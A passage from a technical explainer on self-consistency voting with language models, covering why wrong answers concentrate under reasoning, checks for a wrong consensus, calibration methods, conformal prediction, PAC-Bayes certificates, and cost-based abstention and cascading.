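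An aversion to D can't explain the fall in accuracy, because D was correct as often as any other letter in the original order. Something specific to that order might have helped the models, such as having seen the questions in training, or the fall may be partly chance. With 48 questions, the 95% intervals for mini overlap, at 35–65% before shuffling and 19–41% after.

Ku found almost no effect on a much larger test. After one shuffle of the five options on 1,037 LSAT questions, no model's accuracy changed by more than 0.8 points. The six larger models switched between right and wrong on 0.5% to 6.2% of questions, and the two small ones on 25% to 30%, about equally often in each direction. The small models' answers were unstable, but not because the models preferred certain positions. All of Ku's models write long reasoning before answering, which may make them less sensitive to order, though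 the two tests also differ in subject and difficulty.

### Turning reasoning on and off

Althoubi's comparison of Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B with reasoning on and off also shows how reasoning affects wrong answers. Each model answered 1,171 questions eight times in each mode, with the same weights, question prompt and sampling settings in both. With reasoning off, responses on MATH-500 still averaged about 900 to 1,200 tokens, so the comparison is closer to short versus long chains of thought than to answering with and without one.

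The collision index measures how much wrong answers concentrate. For a question with $n$ wrong samples, of which $n_a$ gave the wrong answer $a$, it is

$$C = \sum_a \frac{n_a(n_a-1)}{n(n-1)}$$

The index is the probability that two wrong samples, drawn at random from the $n$ samples, gave the same answer. Suppose two of eight samples are right and the other six split 4–1–1 among three wrong answers. The index is (4 × 3)/(6 × 5) = 0.4, and the correct answer loses four votes to two. If the six wrong samples all gave different answers, the index would be 0 and the correct answer would win with its two votes. Althoubi averaged the index over all questions with at least two wrong samples.

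Althoubi also measured the fraction of questions on which fewer than half of the samples were right, and called it the danger zone. On the other questions, the correct answer wins the vote almost regardless of how the wrong answers are distributed. Each table cell gives the value with reasoning on, then off. AMC is a set of 83 problems from the American Mathematics Competitions.

| Benchmark | Collision index, 8B | Collision index, 32B | Danger zone, 8B | Danger zone, 32B |
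|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.51 / 0.38 | 0.49 / 0.30 | 3.4% / 11.4% | 3.0% / 11.8% |
| AIME | 0.26 / 0.14 | 0.19 / 0.10 | 17.0% / 79.8% | 13.9% / 78.7% |
| AMC | 0.25 / 0.22 | 0.59 / 0.16 | 6.0% / 30.5% | 4.8% / 31.4% |
| GPQA | 0.77 / 0.65 | 0.74 / 0.61 | 33.9% / 47.0% | 27.3% / 38.8% |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.75 / 0.60 | 0.77 / 0.59 | 15.0% / 21.4% | 11.4% / 18.6% |

Reasoning raised the collision index in all ten comparisons. If reasoning had no effect and the comparisons were independent, this would happen by chance about one time in a thousand, but the comparisons aren't fully independent. Only six of the differences are clearly above zero individually.

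Reasoning makes a model more accurate, so the questions it still gets wrong may be harder than those it gets wrong without reasoning. Althoubi therefore repeated the comparison on questions where both modes gave at least two wrong answers. The index was still higher with reasoning in all nine comparisons that had enough questions, and the median difference fell only from 0.133 to 0.124. This is better evidence than the original comparison, though some of the comparisons use as few as 12 questions.

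Reasoning also cut the number of different answers on the mathematics sets to 43–65% of the number without it. This reduction is harder to interpret because a model that makes fewer mistakes will produce fewer different answers anyway.

Long reasoning plausibly corrects careless slips, which lead to different wrong answers across samples, so the errors that remain are mostly misunderstandings that produce the same wrong answer repeatedly. The experiment doesn't test this explanation. Althoubi suggests that the concentration of wrong answers explains why agreement failed to identify the questions worth voting on in Bahuguna's study. It can't be the whole reason, because Bahuguna's two models had no reasoning mode.

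#### Why voting helps about as much either way

More concentrated errors should make voting less useful. On MATH-500, the raw gains seem to confirm this.

| Model | One sample | Vote over eight | Gain in points | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning on | 94.8 | 96.4 | 1.6 | 31% |
| Qwen3-8B, off | 84.4 | 89.4 | 5.0 | 32% |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning on | 95.8 | 97.0 | 1.2 | 29% |
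| Qwen3-32B, off | 85.4 | 89.8 | 4.4 | 30% |

Voting raises accuracy more than three times as much with reasoning off, but a model that is already right 95% of the time has at most five points left to gain. On MATH-500, voting removed nearly the same share of errors in both groups, 25.0% across four reasoning models and 24.9% across four non-reasoning models. The closeness of those two figures is a coincidence, since individual models ranged from 17% to 32%. On the other four benchmarks, voting removed 16% of errors for the reasoning models and 9% for the non-reasoning models.

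Reasoning has two effects on voting that roughly cancel. On questions the model mostly gets wrong, voting tends to discard the occasional right answer, and reasoning makes this worse by concentrating the errors, so a correct minority is less likely to win. But reasoning also reduces the share of such questions from 36.9% to 13.6% on average.

The first effect is less certain than the second. When some but fewer than half of the samples were right, the correct answer won the vote 9.8% of the time for reasoning models and 14.4% of the time for the others. This difference is in the expected direction, but it could be due to chance because the reasoning models had few such questions.

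Computation is better used on reasoning than on voting. On MATH-500, one sample from Qwen3-8B with reasoning on took 5,251 tokens on average and was right 94.8% of the time. Eight samples with reasoning off took about 9,600 tokens, and their vote was right 89.4% of the time.

### Does training narrow the range of answers?

Both modes in Althoubi's experiment use the same trained weights, so the experiment does not test whether training concentrates errors. Other studies compare a model before and after reinforcement learning that rewards correct final answers.

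Song, Kempe and Munos (2025) provide the most direct evidence on wrong answers in *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems, collected every answer the models gave during training, and drew the same number of answers from the original models. The models in training solved problems faster at first but solved fewer in total, and they gave fewer different answers.

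The range of answers also narrowed on problems that no sample had yet solved. Training adjusts the model according to how much better each sample scored than the others on the same problem, so when all of them are wrong, it has nothing to reinforce. Song and colleagues conclude that the narrowing spread from the solved problems to the unsolved ones.

*The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) similarly finds that reinforcement learning concentrates on problems the model already solves often, and that this strengthens the model's existing biases on unseen problems too.

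*Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (2025) explains mathematically why a trained model repeats its most likely solution. A correct chain that was more likely before training is more likely to gain probability, and it gains in proportion to its starting probability. The first effect occurs because a chain must be sampled to earn a reward. With eight samples per problem, a correct chain with a probability of 10% appears at least once 57% of the time, while one with a probability of 1% appears 8% of the time. The analysis covers only correct chains, so it doesn't directly explain why the model's errors would agree.

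The same limit applies to *BODHI* (2026), which compared trained models with their base model at points where a line of reasoning could continue in different ways. The trained models had stronger preferences between the continuations. According to Althoubi, *BODHI*'s test set contained only correct reasoning.

A narrower range of answers doesn't necessarily make voting worse. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* compared Qwen3-4B before and after reinforcement learning on 120 AIME problems, with 16 samples each.

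| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Different openings per 16 samples | 15.6 | 3.2 |
| Different final answers per 16 samples | 9.4 | 8.0 |
| One sample is right | 10.0% | 19.3% |
| Vote over 16 is right | 16.7% | 25.8% |
| At least one of 256 samples is right | 61.6% | 61.4% |

After training, the model began its reasoning in much more uniform ways, but the number of different final answers fell by only 15%, partly because more samples were right. Voting added about 6.5 points both before and after training. The trained model lost its advantage only when the test was whether any of 256 samples was right, which is relevant to selecting an answer with a verifier but not to voting. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes the same pattern in earlier studies, with better single samples but weaker coverage at large sample counts.

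The gain in accuracy also doesn't seem to require all of the narrowing. In one test, the original model wrote the text but used the trained model's first-choice token wherever the two models' first choices differed, which was about 4% of the time. It was right in 18.4% of samples and gave 8.8 different answers on average. This is one small model, and the paper doesn't claim that the loss of variety caused the weaker coverage.

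### Finding the cause of a wrong consensus

More samples from the same prompt can't expose a wrong consensus, so a user has to change something else. The checks below start with those that need only the same model. The first two need a baseline for how often the winning answer changes between two batches drawn the same way, because it can change by chance when the vote is close.

1. **Shuffle the options.** Rotate four options through four orders, so that each one appears once in every position, and compare which option wins rather than which letter. If the winner changes much more often than in the baseline, the vote depends partly on position. If it stays the same, position isn't the cause, but a tempting wrong option will tempt the model wherever it stands. Options such as "both A and B" need rewriting first. This check doesn't apply to open-ended questions.

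2. **Reword the question.** Keep the facts and change the phrasing, or ask the model to restate what the question wants before solving it. A changed answer suggests that the original vote depended on the wording. In the student data, Zhang and colleagues compared pairs of 50-sample votes by GPT-4.1 mini on the same question, and the winner differed in 40% of GPQA pairs and 82% of AIME pairs. Even when agreement was at least 98%, 17% of the GPQA winners changed, which chance alone would almost never cause. Rewording can't expose a misconception that the model holds however the question is put. For GPT-4.1 on GPQA, Ding found that 28% of questions had a confident wrong answer for every student who ran them, and 50% for at least one. Ku's three different instructions made no significant difference to any model's accuracy on the 1,037 LSAT questions. A careless paraphrase can also change the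 correct answer and raise a false alarm.

3. **Ask another model.** A model from a different provider is the best choice. Disagreement shows that at least one of the two is wrong, though not which. Of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, Tan and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6%. Agreement is weaker evidence, since models share many errors. When GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both got a GPQA question wrong in Ding's test, they chose the same wrong option on 10 of 14 questions.

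4. **Check against known answers.** This is the only check that shows how often a unanimous answer is wrong. If 5 of 100 unanimous answers are wrong, the true rate is probably between 2% and 11%. It gives a rate for a kind of question and can't settle a new one. When several models agree against the answer key, the key itself may be wrong.

Labelled questions can also show whether the other three checks are worth using. Suppose 5% of unanimous answers are wrong, and rewording the question changes 30% of the wrong answers and 3% of the right ones. About 4.4% of unanimous answers then change, and about a third of those were wrong, so a change is a strong warning. But rewording leaves 70% of the wrong answers unchanged, so 3.7% of the unchanged answers are still wrong, only slightly below the original 5%.

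## Correcting the confidence and acting on it

A user with labelled questions can replace each vote share with the measured accuracy of answers with that share. The table shows invented results for 200 labelled questions, with ten samples each. The winning answers have an average vote share of 0.87, but only 73% of them are right. The last three columns give the corrected confidence under three common methods.

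| Winner's vote share | Questions | Right | Binning | Platt scaling | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 100 | 84 | 84% | 83% | 84% |
| 0.9 | 30 | 21 | 70% | 77% | 72% |
| 0.8 | 20 | 15 | 75% | 69% | 72% |
| 0.7 | 20 | 11 | 55% | 61% | 57% |
| 0.6 | 15 | 9 | 60% | 52% | 57% |
| 0.5 | 15 | 6 | 40% | 42% | 40% |

### Binning, Platt scaling and isotonic regression

Binning uses the accuracy in each group as the new confidence. It assumes nothing about how accuracy depends on the vote share, but it estimates each group's accuracy only from that group's questions. Here a share of 0.9 gets a lower confidence than a share of 0.8, probably by chance, because those groups have only 30 and 20 questions. A group that is right about 75% of the time needs 75 questions for a standard error of 5 points. Six such groups need at least 450 labeled questions, and usually more, because most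 questions fall into the top group.

Platt scaling fits a logistic curve to the vote share $s$:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a + bs)}}$$

The program chooses the $a$ and $b$ that make the observed outcomes most likely, here $a = -2.20$ and $b = 3.77$. Every labelled question helps set the whole curve, so Platt scaling needs fewer labels than binning. At a share of 0.8, the standard error is about 10 points for binning and under 4 for Platt scaling. That advantage depends on the true relationship having roughly this shape. *Efficiently Deploying LLMs with Controlled Risk* (2024) fitted a logistic regression on only 50 labelled MMLU questions at a time. The regression worked much better when the model's token probabilities first went through a nonlinear transformation.

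Isotonic regression assumes only that accuracy never falls as the vote share rises. Whenever a group is less accurate than the group with the next lower vote share, the program merges the two and uses their joint accuracy, repeating this until no such pair is left. In the table, it merges 0.6 with 0.7 and 0.8 with 0.9. *BAS* (2026) tested isotonic regression on models' confidence scores and found that 50 to 100 labels gave nearly the best possible result, while 25 or fewer gave clearly worse results.

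*Knowing When to Quit* (2026) points out that isotonic regression gives the top group a confidence of exactly 100% if every question in it was answered correctly. But twelve right answers out of twelve only show, at 95% confidence, that the accuracy is above about 78%. Adding one imaginary right answer and one imaginary wrong answer lowers the group's confidence to 93%.

With several hundred labels, the choice of method matters little. *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026) found that replacing Platt scaling with either of the other two changed the calibration error by only 0.01 to 0.03. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026) compared Platt scaling and isotonic regression on mathematics questions and found that, for Llama-3.1-8B, both left an error between 0.02 and 0.09, with overlapping confidence intervals. Platt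 scaling is a reasonable choice with about 50 labels, and isotonic regression with a few hundred. Users should test whichever method they choose on labelled questions that weren't used to fit it, because binning always looks perfect on the data it was fitted to.

#### Correcting the losing answers too

These methods correct only the winner's share. Temperature scaling, which is unrelated to the sampling temperature, adjusts all the shares together. Singer and colleagues give the formula for answer $k$:

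$$\tilde{p}_k = \frac{p_k^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

With $T = 2$, shares of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 become 0.52, 0.28 and 0.20. A $T$ below 1 sharpens the shares instead. The order of the answers never changes, and the method needs few labels because it fits only one number.

Temperature scaling can't lower the confidence of unanimous votes, however, unless the program smooths the vote shares first. A unanimous answer has a share of 1 and every other answer has 0, and no value of $T$ changes either. Unanimous votes are often where the correction matters most. Singer and colleagues found that on their 39 human-labelled datasets, temperature scaling cut the average calibration error of majority vote shares only from 12.0% to 10.6%. The error fell to 8.5% when, before scaling, they averaged the shares with the output of an older statistical method that estimates how reliable each voter is. That method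 relies on differences between voters, so it can't help when all the votes come from one model and one prompt.

A correction taken from other data can make forecasts worse. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) tried a fixed version of Platt scaling from earlier work, which multiplies the logit of each forecast by $\sqrt{3}$ because language models tend to stay too close to 50%. A forecast of 70% becomes 81%, for example. The Brier score got slightly worse, from 0.152 to 0.154.

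### What a correction can't repair

A correction that depends only on the vote share gives the same confidence to every question with that share. In the table, 16 of the 100 unanimous answers are wrong, and they get the same 84% confidence as the 84 that are right. The corrected confidence is accurate for the group as a whole, but it doesn't help anyone find the 16 wrong answers. As *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) notes, answering only the questions with the highest confidence gives the same accuracy before and after any strictly increasing correction.

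In an extreme case from *Cost-Aware Abstention for LLM-Based IT Ticket Classification* (2026), GPT-4o-mini, with a few worked examples in its prompt, gave a confidence of 100% to every support ticket and was right on 46% of them. Isotonic regression changed every confidence to 48%, close to the actual accuracy, but the AUROC stayed at 0.5, the value for random guessing. Across all the models in that test, isotonic regression cut the calibration error by 86% to 98% and changed the AUROC by at most 0.007.

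Corrected confidence can have a low calibration error and still be useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. In *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (2026), Platt scaling with 1,000 labels per dataset often reduced the calibration error from above 0.4 to below 0.03, yet the Brier scores remained poor. This is probably because the original confidence was only weakly related to correctness. In that case, the best-fitting curve is almost flat and assigns nearly the same confidence to every answer.

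Separating right from wrong unanimous answers requires new information, such as a second model's answer or a vote on a reworded question. Suppose a second model agrees with 70 of the 100 unanimous answers, and 66 of those 70 are right. Of the 30 it disagrees with, 18 are right. Accuracy is then 94% in the first group and 60% in the second. A logistic regression can take the vote share and the second model's agreement as separate inputs, though each extra input needs more labels.

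### Conformal prediction on ranked answers

Conformal prediction returns a set of answers instead of a probability, and guarantees how often such sets contain a correct one. Mouzouni applies it to the ranking that a vote produces:

1. Sample each labelled question several times (Mouzouni used ten), merge equivalent answers and rank them by votes, with ties in random order. Add an extra entry, "none of these", to the end of each list.
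2. Score each question by the rank of its first acceptable answer. A right winner scores 1, and a right runner-up scores 2. If no sample was acceptable, the score is the position of "none of these".
3. Choose a target, such as 90%, and call it $1-\alpha$. Sort the scores of the $n$ labelled questions from lowest to highest. The cutoff is the score in position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$, where the brackets mean rounding up.
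4. For a new question, return that many entries from the top of its list.

Suppose that of 99 labelled questions, 90 have a score of 1, seven have a score of 2 and two have a score of 3. For a target of 90%, the cutoff is the 90th smallest score, which is 1, so the program returns only the winning answer. For a target of 95%, the cutoff is the 95th smallest score, which is 2, so the program returns the top two answers.

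At least 90% of the time, the returned set contains an acceptable answer, or "none of these" when the model never sampled one. This guarantee holds because a new question of the same kind is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the sorted order. It holds however bad the model is, because a worse model gets a higher cutoff.

#### The reliability level

The reliability level is the highest target at which the winning answer alone is enough. It equals the number of labelled questions whose winning answer is correct, divided by $n+1$, where $n$ is the total number of labelled questions. If the winning answer is correct on 90 of 99 questions, the reliability level is 90/100 = 0.90.

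This is almost the same as the vote's measured accuracy, 90/99 = 90.9%. It is an estimate, not a minimum, and is too high nearly as often as too low. With these numbers, the 95% lower limit on the vote's true accuracy is about 85%. Mouzouni reports such a limit beside each reliability level, and the table gives it in brackets for three of the five benchmarks.

| Benchmark | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-4.1 nano | Llama 4 Maverick | Mistral Small |
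|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 94.6% (92.9) | 96.0% (94.5) | 89.8% (87.5) | 95.4% (93.8) | 93.8% (91.9) |
| MMLU | 83.4% (80.6) | 81.6% (78.7) | 66.5% (63.0) | 66.7% (63.2) | 77.8% (74.7) |
| TruthfulQA | 96.8% (95.3) | – | – | 85.3% (82.4) | 84.8% (81.8) |

The level ranged from 66.5% to 96.8% across all the combinations. The highest figure is the least trustworthy because it comes from TruthfulQA, where GPT-4.1 graded its own answers without reference answers. In the same study, GPT-4.1 approved between 38% and 94% of the wrong answers it judged on the other benchmarks. Labels for any of these corrections should come from an answer key, a test suite or a person.

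#### How little it says about one question

The 90% is an average over all questions, so a 10–0 vote and a 4–3–3 vote get the same figure, although the first is probably much more likely to be correct. Someone who needs to tell them apart should use corrected vote shares instead.

Larger sets don't help much either. When the cutoff is 2, a unanimous vote has only one real answer on its list, so the program returns that answer with the warning "none of these", whether the answer is right or wrong. For GPT-4.1 on MMLU, 89% of the questions got this warning. The sets contained an acceptable answer only 84% of the time, below the 90% target, and the guarantee held only because the warning covered the rest.

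The guarantee also assumes that new questions resemble the labelled ones. It fails if the labelled set is unusually easy, if the provider updates the model, or if somebody picks hard questions on purpose. The sampling procedure must also be the same for both sets, so a program that stops early on new questions must have stopped early on the labelled ones. A small labelled set also makes it more likely that the true rate falls well below the target. With 50 labelled questions and a target of 90%, Mouzouni estimates an 11% chance that the true rate is below 85%.

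### Certificates for a system that someone has tuned

The reliability level describes a system fixed in advance, so it tends to be too high for a system picked as the best of many. Li and Long correct for this with a PAC-Bayes certificate, a limit on the true error rate that allows for the search. Before looking at any labels, the user gives each candidate setting $a$ a weight $P(a)$, with the weights adding up to 1. Let $\hat{L}$ be the chosen setting's error rate on $n$ labelled questions and $L$ its true error rate. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

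$$\hat{L}\ln\frac{\hat{L}}{L} + (1-\hat{L})\ln\frac{1-\hat{L}}{1-L} \;\le\; \frac{1}{n}\left[\ln\frac{1}{P(a)} + \ln\frac{2\sqrt{n}\,n(n+1)}{\delta}\right]$$

The left side measures the gap between the two error rates, and the certificate is the largest $L$ that satisfies the inequality. The first term on the right accounts for choosing among settings, and the second accounts for checking the results as often as the user likes. The limit holds for every setting and every $n$ at once, so the user can stop labelling at any point.

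Li and Long used this to choose between votes of 1, 3, 5 and 9 samples for GPT-4.1 mini on GSM8K. With 659 labelled questions, equal weights of 1/4 and $\delta = 0.05$, the right side is 0.032. The five-sample vote was wrong on 3.9% of those questions, which certifies an error rate of at most 10.9%. It was also wrong on 3.9% of the other half of the dataset. The certificates held in all 12,000 random splits they tried.

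That safety comes with a limit almost three times the real error rate. A method specialised for a short list of settings gave a limit of 6.7% on the same data. A user could also choose the setting on half of the 659 questions and measure its error on the other half, which would give a limit of about 6%. The PAC-Bayes certificate is worth the looser limit mainly for someone who keeps adding settings and labels and doesn't want to commit to a plan.

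The table shows how many labels Li and Long's formula needs before the certificate is within twice the true error rate.

| True error rate | 1% | 2% | 5% | 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing among 4 settings | 8,917 | 4,076 | 1,387 | 571 | 201 |
| Choosing among 24 settings | 9,546 | 4,388 | 1,507 | 626 | 223 |

Trying six times as many settings raises the number of labels needed by only 7% to 11%. Proving that a system is very accurate takes far more labels than comparing versions of it. Like the reliability level, the certificate limits the average error rate and gives no guarantee about any single answer.

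### Moving a correction to another model

A correction fitted on one model often fails on another, but Althoubi found that a combination of six confidence signals, including agreement, usually still ranked answers well when fitted on one model family and applied to another. The AUROC was between 0.81 and 0.86 in five of the six transfers, compared with 0.82 to 0.87 for combinations fitted and applied within the same family. In the sixth transfer, from Google's Gemma 3 to Qwen3, it fell to 0.73.

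The probabilities transferred much worse. The combination fitted on Gemma 3 had an expected calibration error of 0.343 on Olmo 3, a model family from the Allen Institute for AI, compared with 0.097 for one fitted on Olmo 3 itself. With an error of 0.343, an answer with a stated confidence of 90% could easily be right only about half the time. Users who set a confidence threshold on Gemma 3 would then accept many more wrong answers than they planned.

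The same care applies to changes in the prompt, the number of samples, the reasoning mode or the kind of question, since all of these affect vote shares. A full new labelled set isn't always necessary, because a user can compare the average corrected confidence with the accuracy on 100 newly labelled questions. That accuracy has a standard error of about 4 points, so a gap of 10 points would be a strong sign that the correction needs refitting.

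### When to answer and when to abstain

The right threshold depends on what mistakes cost. Let $C_w$ be the cost of a wrong answer and $C_a$ the cost of abstaining, for instance the price of having a person answer instead. If the corrected confidence is $p$, answering costs $(1-p)\,C_w$ on average. The system should therefore answer when this is less than $C_a$, that is, when

$$p > 1 - \frac{C_a}{C_w}$$

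If a wrong answer costs $C_w = 50$ dollars and asking a person costs $C_a = 5$ dollars, the confidence threshold for answering is $1 - C_a/C_w = 90\%$. If the person is wrong a fraction $e$ of the time, abstaining costs $C_a + e\,C_w$ and the threshold drops by $e$, so a 4% error rate lowers it to 86%.

On the 200 questions in the first table, a system that applied the 90% threshold to raw vote shares would answer the 130 questions with a share of 0.9 or more and get 25 of them wrong. Those errors would cost 1,250 dollars, and sending the other 70 questions to a person would cost 350, for a total of 1,600 dollars. After correction, no group reaches 90%, so every question goes to a person, at a total cost of 1,000 dollars. The second model from the earlier example would reduce this cost, because the 70 unanimous answers it agrees with are right 94% of the time. Using those answers would cost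 200 dollars in errors, compared with 350 for sending the questions to a person, not counting the extra model calls.

Researchers often choose the threshold directly on labelled questions instead. *Answering the Wrong Question* (2026) describes a common method that tries thresholds from 0.01 to 0.99 and keeps the one with the fewest mistakes, counting both wrong answers and abstentions on questions the model had right. This treats the two mistakes as equally bad, which amounts to a threshold of 50% on a well-corrected confidence. In the table, it would abstain only on the 15 questions with a share of 0.5. A clinic or a law firm would usually want a much higher threshold, and can get one by counting each wrong answer as several mistakes. *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness* (2024) chose thresholds on only 20 labelled questions, and they were substantially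 better than never abstaining, though not quite the best possible.

### Passing hard questions to a stronger model

A system can also pass a question to a stronger model. If that model costs $c$ more to run and is right with probability $q$ on such questions, the expected cost of passing one on is $c + (1-q)\,C_w$. Suppose a wrong answer costs 20 dollars, asking a person costs 5 and running the stronger model costs 0.30. The stronger model's accuracies below are again invented.

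| Winner's vote share | First model right | Stronger model right | Cost of answering | Cost of passing on | Cost of a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 84% | 85% | **3.20** | 3.30 | 5.00 |
| 0.8 or 0.9 | 72% | 82% | 5.60 | **3.90** | 5.00 |
| 0.5 | 40% | 60% | 12.00 | 8.30 | **5.00** |

The stronger model's accuracy on each group matters more than its overall benchmark score, because it is usually less accurate on questions where the first model was unsure. Running the stronger model once on the labelled questions is enough to fill in the third column.

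Ding shows that passing questions with low agreement to a larger model can hurt accuracy when that model isn't better. On GPQA, a cascade through the three sizes of GPT-4.1 was right 36% of the time at its best setting, barely beating the 34% of a cascade that passed on questions at random. The middle model, GPT-4.1 mini, was right 40% of the time when used for every question, while the full-size GPT-4.1 was right only 33% of the time. The cascade did worse than mini alone because it sent the hardest questions to a model that was no better at them.

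Even a router that always chose the right one of the three models would have reached only 44%, so routing had little to offer here. The prompts also didn't ask for written reasoning, and a family in which the largest model is clearly the strongest could give a different result. *Efficiently Deploying LLMs with Controlled Risk*, for example, let each model in a chain answer a question, pass it on or decline it, and found combinations of cost and error rate that no single model could match. A user should therefore compare a cascade with the best single model, as well as with its cheapest and most expensive members.

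Ding found agreement more useful for saving computation. A rule that stopped sampling once the answers agreed used 19.8 samples on average instead of 50, with the same error rate.

### Adding a critique step

An older way to improve the confidence is to change how the model samples. *Mirror-Consistency* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) had the model compare each new response with the current majority answer. When the two differed, the model wrote down what might have gone wrong and added a suggestion to a checklist included in the next prompt. Ten answers took up to 19 calls, so the paper compared the method with an ordinary vote over 20 samples.

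| Model and benchmark | Vote, % correct | With critique, % correct | Vote, ECE | With critique, ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, GSM8K | 85.4 | 86.7 | 0.081 | 0.039 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, SVAMP | 84.5 | 86.1 | 0.044 | 0.042 |
| Qwen-turbo, GSM8K | 77.9 | 79.7 | 0.154 | 0.102 |
| Qwen-turbo, SVAMP | 79.1 | 83.0 | 0.196 | 0.103 |

SVAMP is another set of simple arithmetic word problems. Accuracy rose by one to four points on these tests, except on SVAMP with the stronger Llama 3 70B, where the ordinary vote was ahead, at 94.0% against 93.2%. The better calibration is less impressive, because Platt scaling with 50 labelled questions might have achieved much the same without extra calls. A critique step would be more valuable if it helped separate right answers from wrong ones, but ECE doesn't measure that.

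The method can't draw samples in parallel because each one depends on those before it. For the same reason, the guarantees for early stopping, which assume independent samples, no longer apply. Reasoning models now do much of this checking inside a single chain of thought, so the gains from 2024 may not carry over to them.
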